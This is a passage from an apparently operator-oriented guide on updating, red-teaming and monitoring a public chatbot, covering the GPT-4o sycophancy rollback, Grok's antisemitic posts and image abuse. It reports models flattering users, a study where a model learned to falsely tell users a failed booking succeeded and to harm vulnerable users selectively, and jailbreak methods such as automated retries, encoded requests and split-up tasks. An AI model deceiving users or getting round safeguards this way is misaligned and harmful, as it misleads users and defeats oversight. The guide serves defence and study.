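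OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that ratings alone cause sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally gave good results, as did a trial in which a small share of users received the new model. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns, mainly because the users in the trial liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

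The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have caused new faults.

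The user trial and the new reward signal both measured whether people liked the replies, so the trial could not correct the signal's bias. The testers' unease was the only warning based on anything else, and OpenAI had no rule for how to respond to it.

OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the trial results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback, and announce even subtle changes. A smaller operator can write the first promise into its own procedure by delaying a release until someone has looked into anything odd that a tester reports and nobody can explain.

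### When only a few users are harmed

Sycophancy affected so many people that OpenAI noticed it within days, but training on users' approval can also produce harm that hardly anyone sees. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a small version of the learning loop to study this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Simulated users talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and other language models supplied the users' ratings. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, had the simulated users talk to the new version, and repeated the process.

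Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behavior that earned good ratings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence when they approved of being encouraged. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations vulnerable to this. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information, and harmed them while giving everyone else proper advice. A trial would miss this. In a hypothetical case where the vulnerable 2% approve of 40% of the old version's replies and 90% of the new one's, while everyone else's ratings stay the same, overall approval rises by one point and the update looks successful to the operator.

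Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead. The model could also learn to behave badly from borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless.

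Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, scores were the same as before training.

These users were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would teach a model the same behavior. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of such users, which is plausible for a service with millions of users. They found similar effects in models about three times as large.

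An operator can look for this kind of harm by measuring the change in approval separately for each group and having people read conversations from the group where it rose most. The city could pick out residents whose chats triggered the crisis classifier and read a sample of the candidate's replies to them. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could recognise blatant cases in conversations like those used for training but often missed subtle ones.

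### Approval and release in stages

In step 7, named people approve or reject the candidate before it goes live. The city's reviewer should see the comparison for each group, the testers' notes, a summary of the data the city discarded, and proof that staff can restore the old version. Her decision and reasons go on record.

Then the city releases the candidate to a small, random share of users. It must wait longer at each stage to find rarer faults. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000, staff need to check about 3,000 conversations, which is three divided by the fault's frequency.

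| Share of residents who get the new version | Conversations a day | Time to reach 3,000 | New cases each day until staff withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 days | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 days | 1 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | about 7 hours | 10 |

About three residents will encounter the fault before the city has checked 3,000 conversations, whatever the size of the release. A smaller release helps afterwards, while staff investigate, argue about what they have found and switch back. If that takes five days, a full release will produce 50 more bad replies, compared with five for a 10% release.

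A 1% stage is often too slow for a small operator, so 10% is a better place to start. In April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was five million people, enough to reveal even very rare faults within hours if the company measured the right thing. The table assumes that people or reliable filters check every conversation in the stage.

### What slower learning costs and buys

A chatbot that is updated once a month repeats mistakes that users have already corrected. If the rules on evictions change on the 2nd, residents shouldn't have to wait until the next training round for the right answer. The city can avoid most of this delay by keeping facts in source texts that staff can edit immediately, and using training only for things that can wait, such as tone. Slower learning also takes up staff time, and users may give up on the service if they have to keep correcting the same habit.

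Retraining less often gives the operator fewer chances to release a bad version. Suppose one training round in 100 produces a bad model that nobody stops. The chance of at least one such release in a year is about 11% with monthly rounds and about 97% with nightly rounds. Careful checks also take longer than a night, so nightly rounds would probably have a higher failure rate per round.

Kongsilp's experiments show how fast frequent learning can go wrong. For up to a year, he had very small models shop online for simulated users each day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Each new version was deployed the next morning regardless of its quality. When the judge counted polite thanks as success, three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training.

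A better judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the best possible result for two weeks. Those runs then slowly declined because the judge, while still accepting few failures, accepted few attempts of any kind. By day 60 they did no better than models that had judged their own work. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among accepted attempts predicted the final result well (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a worse result).

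The work has one author and used simulated users and models thousands of times smaller than a commercial chatbot's, so the timings don't transfer. But each model was tested on fixed tasks on most mornings, and an operator could have used such a test to reject a bad update. Keeping the previous version whenever the score dropped would probably have prevented the sudden collapses. It might not have stopped the slow decline, in which no single night's loss was large, so the operator should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

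### Memory kept for each user

Memory immediately changes how a chatbot responds to one person, without anyone comparing a new version with the old one or approving the change. This limits the damage a hostile user can do to others, but memory can reinforce whatever each person brings to the conversation. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so generally. Williams and colleagues warn that people could train a model through their feedback, on purpose or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile.

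Safeguards for a chatbot's memory have to control what it stores and how the stored information can change the chatbot's behavior. BlenderBot 3 stored short summaries, such as that a user had a black cat, and let the user read them. An operator can also filter new entries, set them to expire, and let users correct and delete them. The operator should also keep memory from loosening the rules. If a user's stored notes say that she is a nurse, the chatbot may explain medicines in more technical terms, but the filter for self-harm should apply the same threshold as before.

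Testers usually work with empty accounts, so they don't see how the chatbot behaves with long-standing users. The city could create accounts with invented histories, for example a resident who has told the chatbot for months that his neighbours are spying on him, and compare its replies with those it gives to a new user. If the replies to the invented resident are more likely to confirm his suspicions, the city can correct the problem before it affects real users. An advice service may not need to remember more than the facts of a resident's current case, so the city could also store only those and delete them when the case closes.

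## Testing the safeguards against determined adversaries

The city compares each new version of its chatbot with the old one on the questions that ordinary residents ask. Microsoft also tested Tay on cooperative users, and the bot failed once strangers worked together to break it. An operator can find such weaknesses earlier by red-teaming, which means authorising people to attack its safeguards and report what gets through. Red-teamers look mainly for jailbreaks, ways of making a chatbot do what its rules forbid. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that an attacker can reuse to get past the safeguards on most forbidden requests in a domain.

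### Why persistence works

An attacker who fails can usually try again for nothing. Suppose each try has only a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 18% after 200 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. Software can send 3,000 messages without anyone sitting at the keyboard. In May 2026 a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, showed reporters how this works. When a chatbot refused to help with a biological weapon, the team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express.

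Success rates per try can be much higher than 0.1%. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, or about 3.4% of tries. At that rate, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a 97% chance in 100. The figure is an average over models and tasks, and UK AISI describes the exercise as a test of AI agents, so it may not apply to a plain chatbot.

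The formula also assumes that tries are independent. Attackers learn from refusals, so their odds may improve with each try. If the system doesn't have the weakness they are looking for, no number of tries will help. A success rate is of little use to an operator who doesn't know how many tries the attacker had. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.5 model gives success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts. By the formula, safeguards that stop 99.9% of single tries would still fail in 18% of such campaigns.

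Filters also have less computing power than the chatbots they guard. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, notes that a more capable chatbot can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that the weaker filter does not. WildGuard's near-total failure in Tamil suggests that users can get past a filter this way without any cunning.

Even a filter as capable as the chatbot would lack facts from outside the conversation. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a fatal dose, and reading the whole exchange doesn't reveal which of them is asking. An attacker can also split a project into individually harmless requests and combine the answers. A filter that judges each exchange separately will pass them all, even if it applies its rules correctly. Lowering the threshold enough to block these requests will also block students who ask the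 same things.

### What the theory proves

Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that some of these weaknesses are permanent. They distinguish semantic censorship, which judges a text by its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which judges only its form, as a blocklist does. They say semantic censorship of a chatbot's replies is impossible if the chatbot follows instructions well. A user can ask for the answer in a code that he can reverse but the filter can't, so the filter finds nothing forbidden.

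Glukhov and colleagues add that the filter's task can be undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Chatbots write computer programs, and no method can determine what every possible program will do when it runs. A filter would need such a method to block every harmful program and no harmless one. Filters that judge only form have limits too, because a user can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat filtering as a computer security problem and stop expecting a better classifier to solve it.

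Ball and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that is separate from the model and can observe only its inputs and outputs. They show that filtering either prompts or replies faces serious computational barriers under standard cryptographic assumptions, which hold that certain mathematical problems take an enormous amount of computing to solve.

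Prompts are hard to filter when the filter has much less computing power than the chatbot. An attacker can in principle hide a request behind a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of work to solve. The chatbot can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much smaller filter cannot, so the prompt looks harmless to the filter. Ball and colleagues infer that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, so a company cannot make a capable model reliably safe by attaching a weaker filter to it.

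Both results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that filters are useless in practice. They also don't measure how often a real filter fails or how much work an attacker needs. An operator can weaken the disguise argument by refusing any text its filter cannot read, if it accepts more false alarms. That would not stop the kind of prompt Ball and colleagues describe, which looks ordinary. Their result concerns filters outside the model, so it doesn't directly cover probes, which work inside it, but it doesn't prove that probes work either.

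Glukhov and colleagues also assume that the chatbot can carry out the disguise accurately, which researchers can test. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic gave a Claude model hard multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that disguise the request and the reply. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, where guessing would give about 25%. An attacker who got past the filter this way would receive much worse answers. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an attack that barely reduced performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it, so operators can't rely on jailbreaks to make a chatbot's answers worse.

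Both theories also leave out the consequences an attacker can face, such as losing an account, running out of money or having to start again after the operator repairs the filter. These consequences determine how much effort an attack takes, which red-teaming can measure.

### How to run the test

An operator begins with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want and what they would need from the chatbot. In its threat model for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI assumes that a malicious user would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. For cyberattacks, it expects an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of turns. OpenAI therefore worries less about a single forbidden answer and concentrates on universal jailbreaks, methods that keep working.

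The city faces different adversaries. Someone who wants to embarrass it needs only one screenshot of its chatbot insulting a resident, so the city's testers should count every forbidden reply, including those they cannot reproduce.

Testers need fixed targets, or each will define success differently. Anthropic gives its testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compares the answers of an unguarded chatbot and writes a checklist of the details they contain. A tester succeeds on a question if the guarded chatbot's reply contains at least half as many of those details as the unguarded answer. Anthropic calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. The checklist method doesn't count replies that break the rules but tell the attacker nothing useful, which makes sense for weapons but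 would be wrong for insults.

Outsiders should do much of the testing, since the people who built a filter tend to try the attacks they built it to stop. Anthropic paid testers bounties of up to $25,000, later $35,000, that rose with the number of questions they got the chatbot to answer. It then shifted the rewards further towards universal attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers worked more efficiently when they had sample questions and grading checklists.

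For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations for more than a month, as well as UK AISI. It gave them information that real attackers lack, including the safety monitor's reasoning and a live view of the classifiers' labels. OpenAI had earlier given UK AISI versions of its models without certain guardrails, and had switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could probe the others. This access helps testers find weaknesses sooner, so if a tester finds one in six hours, an attacker without the same access may need longer.

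Determined testers nearly always find a weakness, so the useful result is how much effort they needed, in hours, tries or money. All three measures are flawed. Testers may report their own hours, an expert can do in an hour what takes a novice many, and software can make many tries with little effort. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). These measures also cover only the effort of finding a jailbreak. If someone spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it within minutes.

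### Anthropic's results

Cunningham and colleagues used this method to test the four designs described earlier. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Tries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 tries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
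| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Testers attacked the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, for an estimated 1,736 hours. They averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so they probably used software for many of them. One tester found the only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work.

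The nearly fourfold fall from 0.0187 to 0.0051 is uncertain because the last figure depends on a single discovery. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 tries, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been no better than the cascade, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the final system is better than the first, but very weak evidence that it is better than the cascade.

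The rounds also differed in ways that could raise or lower the figures. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers free access. The filters also protected different Claude models, although Anthropic's earlier work suggests that the filter matters more than the model.

A zero in the last column depends on who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues mention only in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The published figures for the final system come from the bounty method, which also found no universal jailbreak in the cascade, so they don't show that the same experts would fail against the final system. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's study, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces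 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The test shows that most people who try for money cannot find a universal jailbreak of this system. That result is very useful to an operator who worries mainly about amateurs.

### How the effort varies between systems

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time its experts need varies greatly. They looked for attacks that unlocked biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They found one in ten minutes on the older system, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique on the newer one. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

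Much of the variation in how long safeguards take to break is within a single model. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Breaking recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Companies put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, where safeguards also inconvenience fewer legitimate users.

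A vendor's excellent safety results on weapons are almost no evidence of how its model handles harassment or sexual content, which are the harms that people attacking the city's chatbot are likely to want. The city should consider this before it buys a model based on its safety reports.

A model's capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes gains in resistance mostly to the money and work that companies put into building and testing defences. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to defend because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies and the developer cannot fix copies it doesn't host.

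In tests of GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI said it expected further testing to find more like them.

Three weeks later the nonprofit FAR.AI published a much rosier result for the same model family. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five domains. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

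| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | From random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's and UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 are consistent. FAR.AI used known techniques and tested what it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". UK AISI invented new attacks while able to see the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI had worked on blocking those attacks before the launch. A skilled team can break a model in an afternoon even if it resists every published attack.

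Even if all 1,500 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.2% per attack, assuming the attacks were a random sample of what an attacker might try. At that rate, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 more attacks succeeds. FAR.AI's test is most useful for finding weak systems. If a chatbot fails it, the operator has not blocked attacks that other companies already block.

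### Retesting and rapid retraining

When testers report a jailbreak, the operator has to reproduce it, block it and run it again. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of the cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. For GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still failed. Without such regression tests, a later update can make an old jailbreak work again without the operator noticing.

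Blocking a known attack is weak evidence that a safeguard will block similar ones. OpenAI reports that Astra, without any outside filter, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is real progress, but an attacker will look for a request among the remaining 8.5% and reuse it, rather than pick one at random.

Operators can get a more accurate score by keeping some testers' attacks out of the training data and using them only for evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probes only on attacks by people whose work had never been used to train any classifier. If they had split the data by attack instead, near-copies of the same person's method would have appeared in both the training and test sets. Operators should also retest the complete live service, including the software around the classifier, and check each repair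 on harmless traffic.

Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, turn this repair work into the main defence. They start from the assumption that some jailbreaks will always get through, and aim to block each one soon after it appears:

1. The operator collects a few examples of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many variations of them, a step that the researchers call proliferation.
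3. The operator trains its filter further on the variations.
4. It tests the new filter on the original attack, on different attacks and on harmless questions.

In tests built for the purpose, training a filter on a handful of attacks and on similar ones generated from them substantially reduced the success of both the attacks the filter had seen and others it had not. Refusals of harmless questions rose only modestly. Without the generated examples, the filter would have learned little beyond the original handful.

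Blocking jailbreaks quickly forces attackers to keep finding new ones. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find. If the operator needs 30 days to block it, the attacker gets a month of access for seven hours of work. If the operator blocks each one within a day, a month of access takes 30 jailbreaks and 210 hours of work, and more if each fix also stops similar attacks.

The method depends on detecting jailbreaks that the filter missed. Peng and colleagues say real-time detection needs more research. Operators can find these attacks through bounties, through reports from users and public forums, or by having a more capable model reread a sample of conversations later. They also have to screen the examples they collect, as with any training data from users.

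Companies have since adopted much of this approach. UK AISI says some systems have become harder to break partly because universal jailbreaks are found and repaired faster, and OpenAI kept a rapid response team working after it launched GPT-5.6. Neither has published how long a typical repair takes, which would show how well the approach works.

### Making failed tries expensive

Repair limits how long a jailbreak lasts. An operator can also limit how many tries an attacker gets while looking for one. Return to the attacker with a 0.1% chance per try, and suppose the operator detects half of his failures and closes his account the first time. Each try then succeeds (0.1%), fails and ends the account (49.95%) or fails unnoticed, in which case he tries again. His chance of succeeding before he loses the account is

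0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.4995) = 0.2%.

With 1,000 free tries it was 63%. The result depends on how many failures the operator notices:

| Failed tries that the operator detects | Average tries per account | Chance of success per account | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 167 | 17% | 6 |
| 5% | 20 | 2% | 51 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 500 |

In every row the attacker needs about 1,000 tries. Detection only forces him to spread them over more accounts, so its value depends on how hard accounts are to open. He can open 500 in a day if each takes a minute and a throwaway email address, but he needs 500 people's documents if each requires a verified identity. Closing accounts without checking who opens new ones achieves little, as the second ChatGPT account in the Tumbler Ridge case suggests.

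A persistent attacker may be easy to spot, judging by Anthropic's figures. To exclude people who had signed up for other reasons, Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused. That is at least 100 times the final system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic, so counting refusals per account would have exposed a customer who behaved the same way.

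False alarms limit how strict the operator can be. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 requests a year should expect one flag. If one flag closes an account, that person has a 63% chance of losing it within the year. If the operator closes accounts only after three flags in one week, and false alarms occur at random, the risk drops to about one in 16,000 a year, while an attacker's chance of success per account rises only to about 0.6%. The attacker can avoid closure by stopping after two flags each week, but at about four tries a week, 1,000 tries would take nearly five years.

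Some users set off more false alarms than others, however. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every working day. OpenAI therefore takes milder steps before it closes an account. It can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for a program for verified professionals, or withdraw only the most sensitive abilities. GPT-6 Astra also refuses more readily when the company has rated an account higher risk. Verified biologists and security researchers can get more help than the public, though OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

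Attackers are more likely to be caught during a long project than when asking a single question. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of turns, the operator detects half of the failures, and the first detection closes the account. The attacker has a 95% chance of keeping his account through one turn, but only an 8% chance of keeping it through 50. If the jailbreak works on 99% of turns, his chance of lasting 50 turns is 78%. Closing accounts therefore helps most against unreliable jailbreaks, and the operator still has to find and block the reliable ones.

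An operator that rents its model can also take part in this. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each end user's messages, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole service. If the city used these identifiers, one hostile resident could not get everyone's chatbot suspended.

Identity checks can deter people from asking for help, which would be a bigger problem for the city than for most operators. A woman who wants to know how to leave a violent husband, or a tenant without a residence permit, may not ask at all if they must first give a name. The city could answer general questions anonymously, with a low daily limit on messages per device, and require a login only for long conversations or personal cases. Someone could get around the device limit, but doing so 500 times would take effort.

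FAR.AI warns that attackers stopped by one company can simply move to a weaker model. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to keep weapons instructions out of circulation, but it matters less to the city, because someone who wants a screenshot of the city's chatbot abusing a person has to get it from that chatbot.

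## Watching the live system, stopping it and reporting on it

Red-teaming covers only the attacks that testers think of. Once the service is open, the operator also has to find the harmful conversations that its filters let through. These are hard to find because nothing marks them out from the millions of harmless ones.

### Estimating what the filters miss

The simplest method is to read unflagged conversations at random. If a share p of them is harmful, the chance that none of n randomly chosen conversations is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. An operator that reads 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and finds nothing harmful can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 are harmful.

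The 30,000 clean readings are weak evidence that the cheap filter misses little, because harmful conversations were rare even before filtering. In the earlier example, only one in 10,000 of the 10 million daily conversations was harmful. The clean readings are compatible with the filter missing about 995 harmful conversations a day. Since it catches 900, its recall could be as low as 47%.

The filter in that example actually misses 100 harmful conversations a day among the 9.95 million it passes, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, an operator who reads 30,000 of the passed conversations has a 74% chance of finding nothing harmful, and would have to read about 300,000 to expect to find three. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours. Spread over a month, the work would occupy 28 reviewers a day, more than the 16 who handled the whole queue behind the two-stage filter. Even then, finding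 three would be consistent with anywhere from about 20 to 290 missed conversations a day.

Reviewers can find missed harmful conversations with much less reading if they concentrate on scores near the threshold. Suppose 200,000 of the passed conversations score just below it and hold 60 of the 100 misses. Reading 10,000 of these would turn up about three harmful ones, as many as reading 300,000 chosen at random from all passed conversations. The other 40 misses lie among 9.75 million conversations with low scores. They may be the ones the filter is least able to detect, such as a threat in a language it handles badly. An operator that reads only near the threshold will conclude that it should lower the threshold slightly, which would catch some of the 60 and none of the 40. It also needs a random sample of the low scores, even a small one, and has to weight the two samples separately.

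Users can report harm that the filter scored as safe, and their reports also give a rough estimate of the filter's recall. If 50 reported conversations turn out to be harmful and the filter had already flagged 40 of them, its recall is about 80%. The estimate will be too high if users mostly report blatant abuse, which filters catch easily. Some harms go unreported, because a person who has obtained instructions for a weapon won't complain, and neither will someone whose delusion the chatbot is encouraging.

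Appeals reveal the opposite mistake, in which the operator blocks or bans a harmless user. An operator that reverses 30 of 100 appeals doesn't know its false positive rate, because most people who get an unjustified refusal reword the question or leave instead of appealing. The operator can measure these mistakes directly by reading a random sample of blocked replies, which takes little work because few replies are blocked.

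### Alarms and staged releases

Sampling takes weeks to detect a rare failure, so an operator needs alarms for sudden ones. Suppose the filter on the city's chatbot blocks two replies in an average hour. If blocks occur at random, an alarm that goes off at nine blocks in an hour will give about two false alarms a year. The city also needs an alarm for when blocks stop, since a crashed filter blocks nothing. Five hours without a block would happen by chance less than once a year. Traffic falls at night, so the city should compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.

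An alarm that counts the filter's blocks may miss new kinds of harm, because the filter blocks only what it recognises. The city should therefore also monitor information that doesn't depend on the filter, such as complaints, how often people use each feature, and what people say about the bot on social media.

Alarms work better with the staged release described earlier, because the operator can compare the old and new versions during the same hours. If 10% of residents get the new version, the city should expect 1.6 blocks from that group in eight hours. If a fault raised that number to eight, a count that high would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 such periods. Across the whole service, the same fault would raise the count from 16 to about 22, which could easily happen by chance.

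Changes to the written instructions, the filters or the code around the model need the same staged rollout, although operators often release them all at once.

### Who can stop the system

An unnecessary stop costs the city an hour of service, while hesitation can leave an abusive chatbot running all night. One person on duty should therefore be able to stop it without asking anyone, and restarting it should take two people. The city might assign the powers like this:

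| Action | Who may take it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one topic or feature | Any adviser or moderator on shift | 5 minutes |
| Replace the chatbot with a page of phone numbers | Duty worker or engineer on call | 15 minutes |
| Restore the earlier model, instructions or filter | Engineer on call | 1 hour |
| Restart after a full stop | Engineer and the data reviewer together | After they have written down the cause |

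The page of phone numbers matters because some residents will be in crisis when the chatbot disappears.

A stop power that nobody has tried may not work. The city can hold a timed drill every three months, with at least one a year at night and without warning. Drills reveal problems such as an expired password, an old version that cannot read the new source texts, or a phone app that keeps answering after the website has stopped. They also give staff a realistic idea of how long a rollback takes. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

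Two measurements show how well all this works. Time to detection runs from the start of the harm until someone who can act knows about it. Time to containment runs from then until the harm stops. If a chatbot sends ten abusive replies an hour, and staff take nine hours to notice and one to stop it, it sends 100 in total. Halving the time to detection would prevent 45 of them, and halving the time to containment would prevent five. The operator has to take the starting time from its logs, because counting from the first complaint makes detection look faster than it was.

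### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X mention its account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025 to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that supplied the X account.

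Grok then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some to people who had not asked for such content. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that the update had brought back old instructions telling Grok to be unafraid of offending people, match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones. xAI says it identified the instructions through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which one causes the fault.

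The update went live at 11 p.m. on the West Coast and stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Staff noticed the problem that morning, but the company has not said at what time. If it was 8 a.m., detection took nine hours and containment another seven, even though staff could have frozen the account without first diagnosing the fault. The release time probably slowed detection, since it was the middle of the night in the rest of the United States.

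xAI froze only the public account, and people could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. That was enough if the fault lay only in the code for X, as the company later concluded. Staff who have not yet found the cause cannot know this, so an operator should stop every version first and reopen the safe ones later. Dataconomy (2025) dates the account's return to Saturday 12 July. By then xAI had removed the code and apologised, and it was publishing Grok's new instructions.

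The only evidence for this account of the cause comes from xAI. Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but that doesn't fit the replies that nobody had prompted. Czopek thought Grok's training, its instructions and the material it collected had all probably contributed. By xAI's account, the failure happened in the reply loop, where hostile people supplied the words and an instruction made the bot adopt them. That would make it similar to Tay's failure, which also lasted sixteen hours.

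Officials reacted within days. Maginative (2025) reported that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and that its remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission.

### Grok's images of real people, 2025–2026

Six months later, Grok caused much greater harm with a feature that worked roughly as users expected. People on X could post a photograph of someone and tell Grok to alter it. Many told it to undress the people pictured, some of whom were children.

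- **Late December 2025.** The pictures spread across X. AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). It judged 2% of them to be 18 or younger, with Google's Gemini estimating the ages.
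- **3 January 2026.** X made its first official response after nearly a week of criticism. It blamed users, threatened to suspend those who asked for illegal content, and announced no change to Grok, Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported.
- **5 January.** Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. That week, X limited image editing on the network to paying subscribers.
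- **12 January.** Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation.
- **14 January.** X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well, the broadcaster DW reported. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that the block was easy to get round.

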